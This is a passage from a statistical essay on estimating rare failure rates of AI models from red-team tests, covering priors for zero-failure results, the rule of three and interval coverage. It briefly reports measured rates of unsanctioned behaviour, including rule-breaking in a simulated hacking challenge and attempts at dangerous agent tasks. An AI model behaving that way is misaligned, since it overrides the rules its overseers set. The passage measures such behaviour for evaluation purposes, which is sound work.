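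Explicit constants are available for simpler cases. Fischer, Gaunt and colleagues (2022), in *Normal approximation for the posterior in exponential families*, derived error bounds that an analyst can compute from the data. They derived one of these bounds for a Gamma posterior that describes the spread of normal data, but it also covers the Gamma(x+1, 1) posterior of the Poisson limit, where it gives a total variation distance of at most 0.63/√x. For Poisson counts on a logarithmic scale, they calculated the exact error in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This error is about half a standard deviation divided by the square root of the total count. So the error itself, not just the upper bound on it, scales as 1/√x, at least in Wasserstein distance.

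For rare failures, the total variation distance is roughly half the cubic term's average absolute value over the normal curve, which is √(2/π)/(3√x), or about 0.27/√x.

| Failures | Estimated distance | Bound from Fischer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.028 |

Direct calculation for 5 failures also gives 0.12, so the estimate is good even with so few failures. A distance of 0.12 means that, for some range of failure rates, the posterior probability differs from the normal probability by 12 percentage points. The distance falls to 0.05 at about 28 failures and to 0.01 at about 700. These figures are for a normal curve centred on the observed rate, with its width estimated from the data. The width of the theorem's curve depends on the true rate instead, which adds a further error, also of order 1/√λ.

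Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How Good Is Your Laplace Approximation of the Bayesian Posterior?*, suggest one use for a bound on the distance between the posterior and its normal approximation. If the distance is at most A, an interval with probability 95% + A under the normal approximation is certain to hold at least 95% of the posterior. This works only if A is below 5%, since no interval can have a probability above 100%. With the bound of 0.63/√x, that requires at least 158 failures, which is more than most published red-team tests of well-trained models have found. An evaluator who accepts the estimate of 0.27/√x instead would need far fewer.

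The bounds from Kasprzak and colleagues shrink like 1/√n only while certain constants stay bounded as n grows, including one that limits the third derivative of the log-likelihood per observation. In a pass/fail test, that derivative is about 2/θ² when the failure rate θ is small, so it is fixed for a given rate but goes to infinity as the rate approaches zero. The 1/√n rule is therefore correct for each model separately, but its constant gets worse as models get safer, which is why the rule can mislead when failures are rare.

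### Comparing two rare failure rates

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know which of two models fails more often and doesn't need a credible interval for either failure rate. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017), in *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*, asked how much data a Bayesian needs to make this kind of comparison when both events may be arbitrarily rare. Their example is a physician choosing between a routine operation and a new drug, each of which occasionally causes a life-threatening complication.

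They began with a single event. For a wide class of priors, the posterior mean is within a fraction ε of the true rate θ, with probability at least 1−ε, whenever the expected number of failures, nθ, is at least some number N. This N depends on ε and the prior but not on θ. Under the uniform prior, N = 2/ε³ is enough, or 2,000 expected failures for 10% accuracy. That figure comes from a crude inequality, and a normal approximation to the failure count suggests about 270. They also showed that no sample size growing more slowly than 1/θ would suffice as θ shrinks.

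Suppose model A's failure rate is at least c times model B's. If A's expected failures are large enough and B receives a reasonable share of the attempts, then with high probability the posterior mean for A will be close to c times the posterior mean for B, or higher. The best previous result, published by Diaconis and Freedman in 1990, would have required A's expected failures to exceed a threshold inversely proportional to A's failure rate, so a rate ten times lower would have needed a hundred times as many attempts. Fudenberg and colleagues reduced this to ten times as many.

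Comparing two failure rates is easier than putting an interval around each, because only the model that fails more often needs many expected failures. The UK AISI's simulated hacking challenge produced 60 failures in 499 attempts when the rules said nothing about internet use and 2 in 500 when they were more explicit. Two failures are too few for a normal approximation to the second rate, but the gap between 2 and 60 is enough to conclude that the explicit rules made a large difference. Still, the theorem concerns posterior means and does not guarantee the coverage of an interval around either rate.

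The result requires a prior that behaves like a power of θ near zero. Every Beta prior does, including the uniform and Jeffreys priors. A prior with density proportional to e^(−1/θ) does not, because it vanishes exponentially fast as θ approaches zero. Under this prior, the data requirement grows like 1/θ². After 10 failures in 10,000 attempts, an observed rate of 0.1%, the posterior still peaks near 1%. Yet this prior satisfies the regularity premise, because it is positive and continuous at every rate strictly between 0 and 1.

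Even among Beta priors, the threshold N grows with the number of imaginary observations the prior contributes, so an evaluator who starts with a strong opinion needs more real failures than one who starts with the uniform prior.

### Reading the sample size off the count

The table gives the expected failures for three budgets.

| Failure rate | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
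| 10% | 50 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 |

With 500 attempts, the sample-size premise is reasonable at a failure rate of 10%, doubtful at 1% and false at anything much lower. With 100,000 attempts, it is reasonable down to about 0.1%. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester would need five million attempts to expect 50 failures. The table has no sharp boundary, so where an evaluator draws the line depends on how much error in the normal approximation they can tolerate.

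The evaluator doesn't know which row applies, but the premise depends on the expected number of failures, λ = nθ, which the observed count x estimates. After 50 failures in 500 attempts, the 95% credible interval for λ runs from about 38 to 65, and the normal approximation is fairly good throughout that range. After 2 failures, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 7, and the approximation is poor throughout. The circularity in the sample-size premise is therefore mostly harmless in practice, since an evaluator can look at the number of failures instead of the number of attempts.

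A small number of observed failures usually means that the expected number is too small for the normal approximation. If the test finds no failures, the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both 0, so there is no normal curve to assess. In the Poisson limit, the posterior is then a Gamma distribution whose shape depends only on the prior's parameter a.

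## No failures observed: how the prior sets the bound

Well-trained models often complete a small red-team test without a failure. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports how often several Claude models showed unsanctioned behaviour in eleven simulated environments. In one environment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, showed none in 1,448 runs.

The probability of observing no failures in n trials is (1−θ)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nθ) when the failure rate θ is small. This probability is about 5% at a failure rate of 3/n, 90% at 0.1/n and 99.9% at 0.001/n. A test with no failures is therefore strong evidence against rates several times larger than 1/n, but it barely distinguishes between rates far below 1/n. The relative posterior probabilities of those lower rates depend almost entirely on the prior.

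### Three bounds from one clean test

Under the uniform prior, the posterior after n clean attempts is Beta(1, n+1), with density (n+1)(1−θ)ⁿ. The probability that θ exceeds some value U is (1−U)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper credible bound:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)) ≈ 3.0/n,

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996.

Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior for the expected number of failures, λ = nθ, is close to Gamma(1/2, 1), which is the distribution of half the square of a standard normal variable. A standard normal variable lies within 1.96 of zero 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on λ is about 1.96²/2 = 1.92, and the bound on θ is about 1.92/n.

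A third prior, Beta(0.05, 1), has density proportional to θ^(−0.95), which rises even more steeply than the Jeffreys density as θ approaches zero. It adds only a twentieth of an imaginary failure. The posterior for λ is then close to Gamma(0.05, 1), whose 95% quantile is 0.27, so the bound is 0.27/n.

The table applies these priors and a fourth, Beta(1/3,1/3), to Haiku 4.5's 1,448 clean runs. The last column gives the posterior probability that a second test of the same size would find at least one failure. In the Poisson limit, this probability is 1 − 2^(−a), where a is the prior's count of imaginary failures.

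| Prior | a | 95% bound on λ | 95% bound on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in a second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 3.00 | 0.207% (1 in 480) | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 1.92 | 0.133% (1 in 750) | 29% |
| Beta(1/3,1/3) | 1/3 | 1.47 | 0.102% (1 in 980) | 21% |
| Density proportional to θ^(−0.95) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.018% (1 in 5,400) | 3% |

The highest bound is eleven times the lowest, although the data are the same. An evaluator with a uniform prior would need about 16,000 runs without a failure to report the bound that the steepest prior gives after 1,448.

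Observing one failure removes most of this disagreement. In another environment, Haiku 4.5 showed unsanctioned behaviour once in 1,496 runs. The uniform, Jeffreys and steepest priors give bounds of 0.32%, 0.26% and 0.21%, so the highest is about one and a half times the lowest.

### The rule of three

A frequentist can bound the failure rate without a prior, even when a test finds no failures. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound, U, is the failure rate at which n independent trials would have a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1−U)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives U ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to a medical audience in 1983, with examples such as a surgeon who had a perfect record so far.

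The uniform-prior bound has n+1 where the Clopper–Pearson bound has n, so it equals the Clopper–Pearson bound after one more attempt without a failure. At 1,448 attempts, the two differ by less than 0.1%. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that none of the other popular frequentist methods leads to the rule of three. Among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with it.

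They also warn against treating 3 as an upper limit on the number of failures in a future test. The rule bounds the average count, and the actual count varies around it. Under the uniform prior, a second test of the same size has k failures with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The probability of at most 3 failures is therefore 93.75%, so a 95% limit would have to be 4.

The rule also doesn't mean that there is a 5% chance that the rate is 3/n or more, unless the prior happens to make it so. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) illustrates the mistake with a physicist who observes no events when a model predicts 3.0 on average. Under the model, this result has a 5% probability, but the probability that the model is true also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Suppose the only alternative is a rate of exactly zero. A physicist who was 50% sure of the model beforehand should now be about 5%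 sure, while one who was 99% sure should still be 83% sure.

Some evaluators may prefer to set a tolerance first and test until they can claim that the failure rate is below it. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) describes such a rule, which declares a rate practically zero after enough consecutive attempts without a failure. For a tolerance of 1%, the rule requires 299 attempts. An acceptable model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure.

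### What happens if the true rate is exactly zero

The regularity premise excludes true values on the boundary, but Bochkina and Green (2014) proved a version of the theorem for this case in *The Bernstein-von Mises Theorem and Nonregular Models*. Their motivating problem was a form of medical imaging that estimates the amount of radioactive tracer in each part of the body, which may be zero in some parts.

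The ordinary proof fails at a true failure rate of zero because the log-likelihood has a nonzero slope at its peak. When the true rate is strictly between 0 and 1, the slope at the peak is zero, so the leading term of the Taylor expansion is quadratic. When the true rate is zero, all n attempts pass, and the log-likelihood of a rate θ is n log(1−θ). This is highest at θ = 0, where its slope is −n, so the leading term is linear and the likelihood is approximately e^(−nθ).

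Suppose also that the prior density behaves like θ^(α−1) near zero, up to a constant factor. The uniform prior has α = 1 and the Jeffreys prior has α = 1/2. For any Beta prior, α is the count of imaginary failures a. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives θ^(α−1)e^(−nθ), which is the shape of a Gamma distribution. For a single failure rate, the theorem becomes

sup over B of | P(nθ in B | data) − Gamma(α, 1)(B) | → 0 as n → ∞.

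This result has the same form as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem and uses the same total variation distance, but it differs in two ways. First, the posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of attempts therefore divides the upper bound by four when the true rate is zero, but only halves the width of the interval when the true rate is 35%. Second, the limit still depends on α, however much data is collected. Bochkina and Green stress that the statistician chooses this exponent freely and that it does not depend on the data.

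In their Poisson example, each of n observations is a count with mean θ, and the true θ is zero, so every count is zero. With a prior proportional to θ^(α−1), the posterior is exactly Gamma(α, n) for every n. The 95% credible interval runs from 0 to 1.92/n when α is 1/2 and from 0 to 0.27/n when α is 0.05. As α approaches zero, so does the upper end of the interval, even if n is 1. By choosing a small enough α, an evaluator could therefore report a correctly calculated upper bound as small as they liked after a single passing attempt.

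The binomial example has several groups of trials, each with its own rate, so it fits a red-team test that records results separately for each kind of attack. Suppose an evaluator divides 10,000 attempts equally among four kinds of attack, uses a Jeffreys-like exponent of 1/2 for each, and one kind has a true rate of zero. In the limit, the posteriors for the other three rates are normal and the prior has no effect on them. The posterior for the fourth is a Gamma distribution, which gives an upper credible bound of 1.92/2,500, or about 0.08%. The ordinary theorem therefore supports three of the intervals in the evaluator's report, while the upper end of the fourth depends on the prior.

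At some boundaries, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. The posterior then still narrows like 1/√n and approaches a normal curve cut off at the boundary. The slope at the boundary is never zero for pass/fail tests or Poisson counts.

When the true failure rate is strictly between 0 and 1, the Fisher information limits how precise an estimate can be in large samples, so a very short interval cannot also be reliable. Bochkina and Green found no such lower limit on the interval's length when the true rate is zero, which they say raises questions about what efficient estimation means there. An interval that starts at zero contains a true rate of zero however short it is, but a short one may miss a small positive rate.

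### A tiny rate is not zero, but the data may look the same

One could object that the failure rate is never exactly zero. A language model picks each token at random from a distribution that gives every token some probability, so every harmful answer has some chance of appearing unless the sampling settings exclude some tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) say that the probability of a harmful output is "rarely exactly zero". On prompts where ordinary sampling had produced no harmful output, they proved positive lower bounds for most of the settings they tried, ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

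The reply is correct for most sampled models, so the regularity premise holds for them. This helps the evaluator little, because the sample-size premise still fails, and at a rate of 10⁻³⁴ no conceivable test would be large enough.

When the true failure rate θ₀ is very low, a test with a realistic budget almost always produces the same data as it would at a rate of zero. The probability of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1−θ₀)ⁿ, which is close to λ = nθ₀ when λ is far below 1. This probability is also the total variation distance between the distributions of the failure count at rates θ₀ and zero. With 1,448 attempts and a rate of one in a million, λ is about 0.0014, so more than 99.8% of tests find no failures. Each of those tests gives exactly the same posterior as it would at a true rate of zero, so the prior parameter α matters just as much.

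Bochkina and Green's theorem therefore describes the posterior in nearly all tests with λ far below 1, even though the true rate is positive. Its Gamma limit is also accurate at modest sample sizes. With a uniform prior and 500 attempts without a failure, the exact bound is 0.596% and the Gamma approximation is 0.599%.

### The dispute over which prior to use

Statisticians have proposed several default priors for evaluators who have no strong opinion. In *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, Kerman (2011) notes that after zero events the posterior quantiles, measured in units of 1/n, depend only on the prior. He regards the label "noninformative" for these priors as more a convention than a description.

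Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior. Kerman reports that they had earlier criticized priors with an exponent below 1, especially those close to zero, in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), using examples in which the prior seemed to affect the posterior too much. Beta(0.05, 1) is an extreme example of such a prior. Before any testing, it puts 79% of its probability on failure rates below 1% and 35% on rates below one in a billion, so a low bound after a test with no failures mostly reflects the evaluator's assumptions.

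In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) extends the case for the uniform prior to tests with more than two outcomes. He shows that a rival "overall objective" prior is inadequate when some counts are zero. Evaluators face this problem when a grader sorts failures into many types and some never occur.

After 1,448 clean attempts, a prior that is flat from 0 to 1% and zero above gives the same bound as the uniform prior, 0.207%, because the data have already ruled out the higher rates. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to all symmetric priors, including the uniform one, because they put half their probability on rates above 50%, which hardly anybody believes about a rare event. That half has little effect on the bound here. The bound depends more on the assumption that the density stays flat down to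 zero, which gives rates between 0.01% and 0.1% nine times the prior probability of rates below 0.01%.

That assumption makes the uniform prior pessimistic when events are rare. Kerman calculates that after one event in a large number of trials, the prior puts about 74% of the posterior probability above the observed rate. After a test with no failures, it also implies an even chance that another test of the same size will find at least one. A developer who has fixed every known weakness may consider that too pessimistic, but for a safety claim, overestimating the failure rate is usually better than underestimating it.

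The Jeffreys prior does not depend on the scale used for the failure rate, and Kerman notes that advocates of objective Bayesian methods support it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses the prior in one of its methods for forecasting how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. The method fits a straight line on logarithmic scales to Jeffreys-smoothed counts. A count of zero has no logarithm, but the smoothing replaces it with half a failure. The forecast for a kind of misbehaviour that never occurred in testing therefore depends on that half. The prior also has an infinite density at zero, so both the prior and a test with no failures pull the posterior towards zero.

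Kerman proposes a Beta(1/3,1/3) prior, which makes the posterior median approximately equal to the observed rate, so the true rate is about equally likely to be above or below it. In the example of one event in 40 trials, the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds the observed one is 50.8%, compared with 57.0% under the Jeffreys prior and 72.6% under the uniform prior. This is a good argument for the prior when there has been at least one failure, but it doesn't apply after a test with no failures, because the observed rate is then zero and the whole posterior lies above it.

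The Haldane prior, Beta(0,0), is the limit as the numbers of imaginary failures and passes shrink to zero. It is flat in the log-odds, and its posterior mean equals the observed failure rate. After a test with no failures, however, the posterior density is proportional to 1/θ near zero, and the area under it is infinite, so there is no posterior distribution and no bound. Priors close to Haldane, such as one with density proportional to θ^(−0.95), do give a bound, but it depends on how close to Haldane the evaluator chose to go.

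The uniform prior is the most defensible of these defaults for a red-team test with no failures. Its bound nearly equals the Clopper–Pearson bound, which someone who rejects the prior can still accept. This agreement follows from exact binomial probabilities and does not depend on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

Even the instruction to use a uniform prior can be ambiguous. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) revisits Phuong and colleagues' evaluation of two Gemini models, which tested whether an agent would complete a dangerous task with four milestones. The testers started the agent ten times at each milestone, and no run reached the next. With independent uniform priors on the four milestone probabilities, they reported a 97.5% upper credible bound below 1 in 2,700 for the whole task. Forty unsuccessful attempts at the whole task, with a uniform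 prior on its overall success rate, would have given a bound of about 1 in 12.

Part of this gap comes from multiplying the four probabilities, which is an assumption about how the task works. The priors also differ, because four independent uniform priors put about 32% of their combined probability on an overall success rate below 1%, while a single uniform prior puts 1% there.

### Using what the evaluator already knows

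Winkler and colleagues prefer that evaluators base the prior on their actual beliefs rather than use a default. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused them in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, more than ten times the old agent's known rate. They suggest a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgements, and with this prior the upper bound after the trial falls to 0.11%.

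The two judgements seem reasonable, but the fitted prior has an exponent of 0.042, so it is even closer to the Haldane prior than the steepest prior in the table. It puts about two-thirds of its probability on reaction rates below one in a million. A doctor who expected the new agent to resemble the old one would probably disagree with that. The low bound therefore depends on a feature of the Beta curve that nobody was asked about.

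*Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) examines the same problem. Suppose an evaluator expects a rate of about one in 1,000 and gives that opinion the weight of ten imaginary attempts. The natural choice is Beta(0.01, 9.99), which has the expected rate as its mean but puts about half of its probability below 10⁻³⁰. The paper proposes fixing how spread out the prior is and then choosing the one with the highest density at the expected rate, instead of matching the mean. An evaluator who uses an informative prior for a rare failure should at least check how much probability the prior puts on rates far below 1/n.

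*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) starts instead from the decision, reducing the choice of prior to asking an expert whether certain borderline priors are plausible. For Haiku 4.5, an evaluator could ask which priors would give a 95% bound below 0.1%. With 1,448 clean runs, the exponent has to be about 0.32 or less. Neither the uniform nor the Jeffreys prior qualifies, so anyone who claims a bound below 0.1% has to defend a prior steeper than both. Evaluators can also choose a deliberately pessimistic prior.

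A pessimistic bound can be the wrong input to a later calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, Casey, who was the first to test positive for a rare genetic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 13,000 on the test's false-positive rate. If a doctor uses that bound as the actual rate, the chance that Casey has the disorder is only 1.8%. If the doctor uses the mean of Winkler and colleagues' posterior, 1 in 14,000, the chance is 5.3%. The cautious bound makes the disorder look less likely, and using such a bound for a monitor that had never raised a false alarm would likewise make its first alarm easier to dismiss.

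### How little a clean result can prove

One can also measure the evidence in a clean test without choosing a prior density. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two specific failure rates by their likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at one rate divided by its probability at the other. For 520 clean attempts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is

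(0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77.

An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should afterwards give the higher one a probability of about 44%. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is close to e^(−λ/2), where λ is the expected number of failures at the higher rate, here 0.52. As with the normal approximation, the number of attempts affects the result only through the expected number of failures.

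When failures are more common, a clean test is much stronger evidence. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean attempts shift the odds by a factor of about 14 towards the lower rate. Kaur argues from such cases that critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless go too far. When one rate is half the other and the test has 520 attempts, a clean result is stronger evidence than exactly one failure if the higher rate is above about 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, exactly one failure favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would normally have produced more.

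Kaur also calculates the probability that a model with true failure rate θ shows no failures in n attempts, which is (1−θ)ⁿ if the attempts are independent. She calls this the false-certification probability because it is the chance that the model would be approved if every model with no observed failures were approved.

| True failure rate | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
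|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of showing no failures in a 520-attempt test. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 attempts, but the largest of the eight evaluation suites she examined has 2,100.

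How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. A test with no failures then justifies release only if it shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100. That takes 915 attempts when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Using the likelihood ratio avoids the dispute over the shape of the prior near zero, but the regulator still has to choose the two rates and the starting odds.

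When 520 attempts produce no failures and the suspected failure rate is near 0.01%, Kaur advises the laboratory to report the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, about 1 in 174, instead of saying that it observed no harmful outputs.

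## How often credible intervals contain the true rate when failures are few

We can find the coverage of an interval for a pass/fail test without a limit theorem by adding up the probabilities of the failure counts whose intervals contain the true rate. When failures are rare, the Poisson limit applies, and this sum depends on the expected number of failures λ rather than on the budget n. Multiplying both ends of each interval by n simplifies the arithmetic by turning an interval for the failure rate into an interval for λ.

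### Adding up the counts

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 in 500 and the test makes 500 attempts, so the expected number of failures, λ, is 1. If x failures occur, the plain normal approximation gives a 95% interval for λ of x ± 1.96√x.

| Failures | Normal 95% interval for λ | Contains 1? | Probability of this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | No | 36.8% |
| 1 | −0.96 to 2.96 | Yes | 36.8% |
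| 2 | −0.77 to 4.77 | Yes | 18.4% |
| 3 | −0.39 to 6.39 | Yes | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0.08 to 7.92 | Yes | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.62 to 9.38 | Yes | 0.3% |
| 6 or more | Starts at 1.20 or higher | No | Under 0.1% |

This "95%" interval contains the true rate only when the test finds 1 to 5 failures, so its coverage is the total probability of those counts, 63.2%. Nearly all the misses come from tests with no failures, where the interval is a single point at zero.

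The same sum gives the coverage of any other interval. Two frequentist intervals, the Clopper–Pearson and the Wilson, are useful for comparison. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, contains every rate θ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ, with the standard error calculated from θ itself. The normal interval uses a standard error estimated from the data instead, so it has zero width when x is zero. In the Poisson limit, the Wilson interval contains λ whenever |x − λ| ≤ 1.96√λ.

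The table gives the coverage of five nominal 95% two-sided intervals in the Poisson limit. Both Bayesian intervals are equal-tailed.

| λ | Normal | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 91.0% | 98.6% | 91.0% | 98.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 92.0% | 98.1% |
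| 2 | 86.4% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 96.6% | 91.7% | 96.6% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 92.8% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 94.9% | 94.4% | 95.3% | 94.4% | 95.3% |

At 50 expected failures, all five intervals contain the true rate close to 95% of the time, as expected from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. At one expected failure, the normal interval is useless, but the two Bayesian intervals' coverage is still within about three percentage points of 95%. The theorem cannot explain their accuracy here, because it justifies a Bayesian interval by its closeness to the normal one.

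The normal interval's coverage can fall as λ rises, for example from 86.4% at λ = 2 to 79.7% at λ = 3. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example with a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage climbs to 94.5% as the number of trials grows to 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. At 592 trials the expected count is 2.96, and the interval after a single failure, which ends at about 2.96/n, no longer reaches the true rate. Coverage drops by about 15 percentage points because about 15% of tests find exactly one failure. It recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials and falls again to 85.2% at 954, when the interval after two failures stops reaching the true rate. Every interval that depends only on a whole-number count has similar jumps in coverage, including the Bayesian ones.

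Textbooks often allow the normal interval once the expected number of failures, λ, reaches 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues calculate that with many trials its coverage can still be as low as 87.0% when λ is at least 5, and 90.5% when λ is at least 10. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage under the same conditions is 93.6% and 93.8%, respectively.

Some textbooks apply the threshold to the observed count instead, because nobody knows the expected count. Brown and colleagues dismiss such rules as useless for guaranteeing coverage, which is an average over all the counts that might have occurred. If λ is 1 and an evaluator reports an interval only after five or more failures, every reported interval based on a uniform prior starts at 2.2 or higher and so excludes λ. The observed count is still a good guide to how close the posterior is to normal, but using it to decide when to report an interval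 changes the coverage.

### Intervals that start above the true rate

With 500 attempts and a uniform prior, the lowest possible equal-tailed interval runs from about 0.005% to 0.73%, so no possible interval contains a true rate of 1 in 100,000. In terms of λ, the lower end is −ln 0.975, or about 0.0253, and coverage is zero for any smaller λ.

Just above that point, coverage jumps to 97.5%, because nearly all tests find no failures and their intervals now contain the true rate. Coverage then falls as λ increases. The interval after one failure starts at λ = 0.242, so between 0.0253 and 0.242 only tests with no failures give intervals that contain the true rate, and coverage equals the probability of finding no failures, e^(−λ). Just below 0.242, coverage is 78.5%. With 500 attempts, λ = 0.242 corresponds to a true rate of about 1 in 2,070. About one in five tests of a model with that rate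 finds at least one failure and gives an interval entirely above the true rate.

In these misses the interval overstates the failure rate, so they do little harm to a safety claim. They matter more when an evaluator uses the interval's lower end, for example to claim that a model fails at least as often as some threshold or that an update made it worse. An equal-tailed interval always excludes zero, even when the test found no failures, so a lower end above zero is not evidence that failures occur.

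The Jeffreys interval has the same defect on a smaller scale. After no failures, its lower end is about 0.0005/n, or one in a million for 500 attempts. Brown and colleagues set the lower end to zero whenever the count is zero, because coverage would otherwise tend to zero as the true rate approaches zero. Many evaluators could adopt this convention without changing anything else. It adds the lower 2.5% tail to the equal-tailed interval, which then holds 97.5% of the posterior instead of 95%.

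Setting the lower end to zero after no failures fixes coverage at the very lowest rates but not the later dip. Coverage under the uniform prior still falls to 78.5% just below λ = 0.242, because the interval after one failure is unchanged. Under the Jeffreys prior, it falls to 89.8% just below λ = 0.108. Brown and colleagues also describe a modified Jeffreys interval that sets the lower end to zero after one failure as well. After no failures, it uses the Clopper–Pearson upper end, which raises the limit from about 2.5/n to about 3.7/n. Raising this limit removes a more dangerous dip just above λ = 2.5, where a test that finds no failures gives an interval that ends below the true rate.

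Another solution is to report the highest-density interval, which contains the failure rates with the greatest posterior density that together hold 95% of the probability. When a test finds no failures, the posterior density under a uniform prior falls from its peak at zero, so the interval runs from zero to 3.0/n. With 500 attempts, it ends at 0.60%, compared with 0.73% for the equal-tailed interval. Its coverage is above 95% for every λ below about 3, because its lower end is also below that of the equal-tailed interval after one or more failures. Dalitz (2018) notes in *Construction of Confidence Intervals* that an interval of this kind can cover well even though its flat prior is rarely realistic.

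But the result depends on the prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, the highest-density interval after a test with no failures ends at 1.92/n, and when the true rate is just above that point, highest-density intervals contain it only about 84% of the time. Brown and colleagues likewise found that the highest-density Jeffreys interval has worse coverage than the equal-tailed one. An evaluator who works with the logarithm of the failure rate also gets a different highest-density interval from the same posterior.

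### Upper bounds

An upper credible bound misses the true rate only when it is too low, and the results for the two priors differ more here than in the two-sided table.

Under the Jeffreys prior, the 95% upper bound on λ, the expected number of failures in a test, is 1.92 when no failures occur. If the true λ is slightly higher, this bound is too low in every test with no failures, which is e^(−1.92), or nearly 15%, of tests. Coverage is therefore about 85%. Running more attempts only moves this shortfall to a lower failure rate, from just above 0.38% with 500 attempts to just above 0.0038% with 50,000.

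Suppose a regulator approves any model whose 95% upper bound is below 0.4%, and developers run 500 attempts. With the Jeffreys prior, a test with no failures gives a bound of 0.383%, so the model passes. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.4% would pass this way in 13.5% of tests, while the regulator presumably expected at most 5%. With the uniform prior, a test with no failures gives a bound of 0.596%, so the model does not pass.

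The uniform-prior bound avoids this problem for an exact reason. Imagine failures that arrive at random at an average of one per unit of time. The number that arrive by time U has a Poisson distribution with mean U, and the waiting time until failure number x+1 has a Gamma(x+1, 1) distribution. That failure arrives after time U exactly when at most x failures have arrived by then. Hence

P(Gamma(x+1, 1) > U) = P(Poisson(U) ≤ x).

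The left side is the posterior probability, under the uniform prior, that λ exceeds U after x failures. The right side is the probability of seeing x failures or fewer if λ were equal to U. The Bayesian 95% upper bound is the U that makes the left side 5%, and the frequentist bound is the U that makes the right side 5%, so the two bounds are the same. The frequentist bound has at least 95% coverage at every λ by construction, so the Bayesian bound does too. This argument doesn't use a normal approximation, and it holds for any number of failures, including zero.

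With a finite number of attempts, the two bounds differ slightly because the uniform prior adds one imaginary pass. At 500 attempts and true rates below 2%, the coverage of the uniform-prior bound can fall below 95% but stays above 94.9%. The table compares three upper bounds in the Poisson limit, where the normal bound for x failures is x + 1.645√x.

| λ | Normal 95% bound | Jeffreys 95% bound | Uniform-prior 95% bound |
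|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 80.1% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
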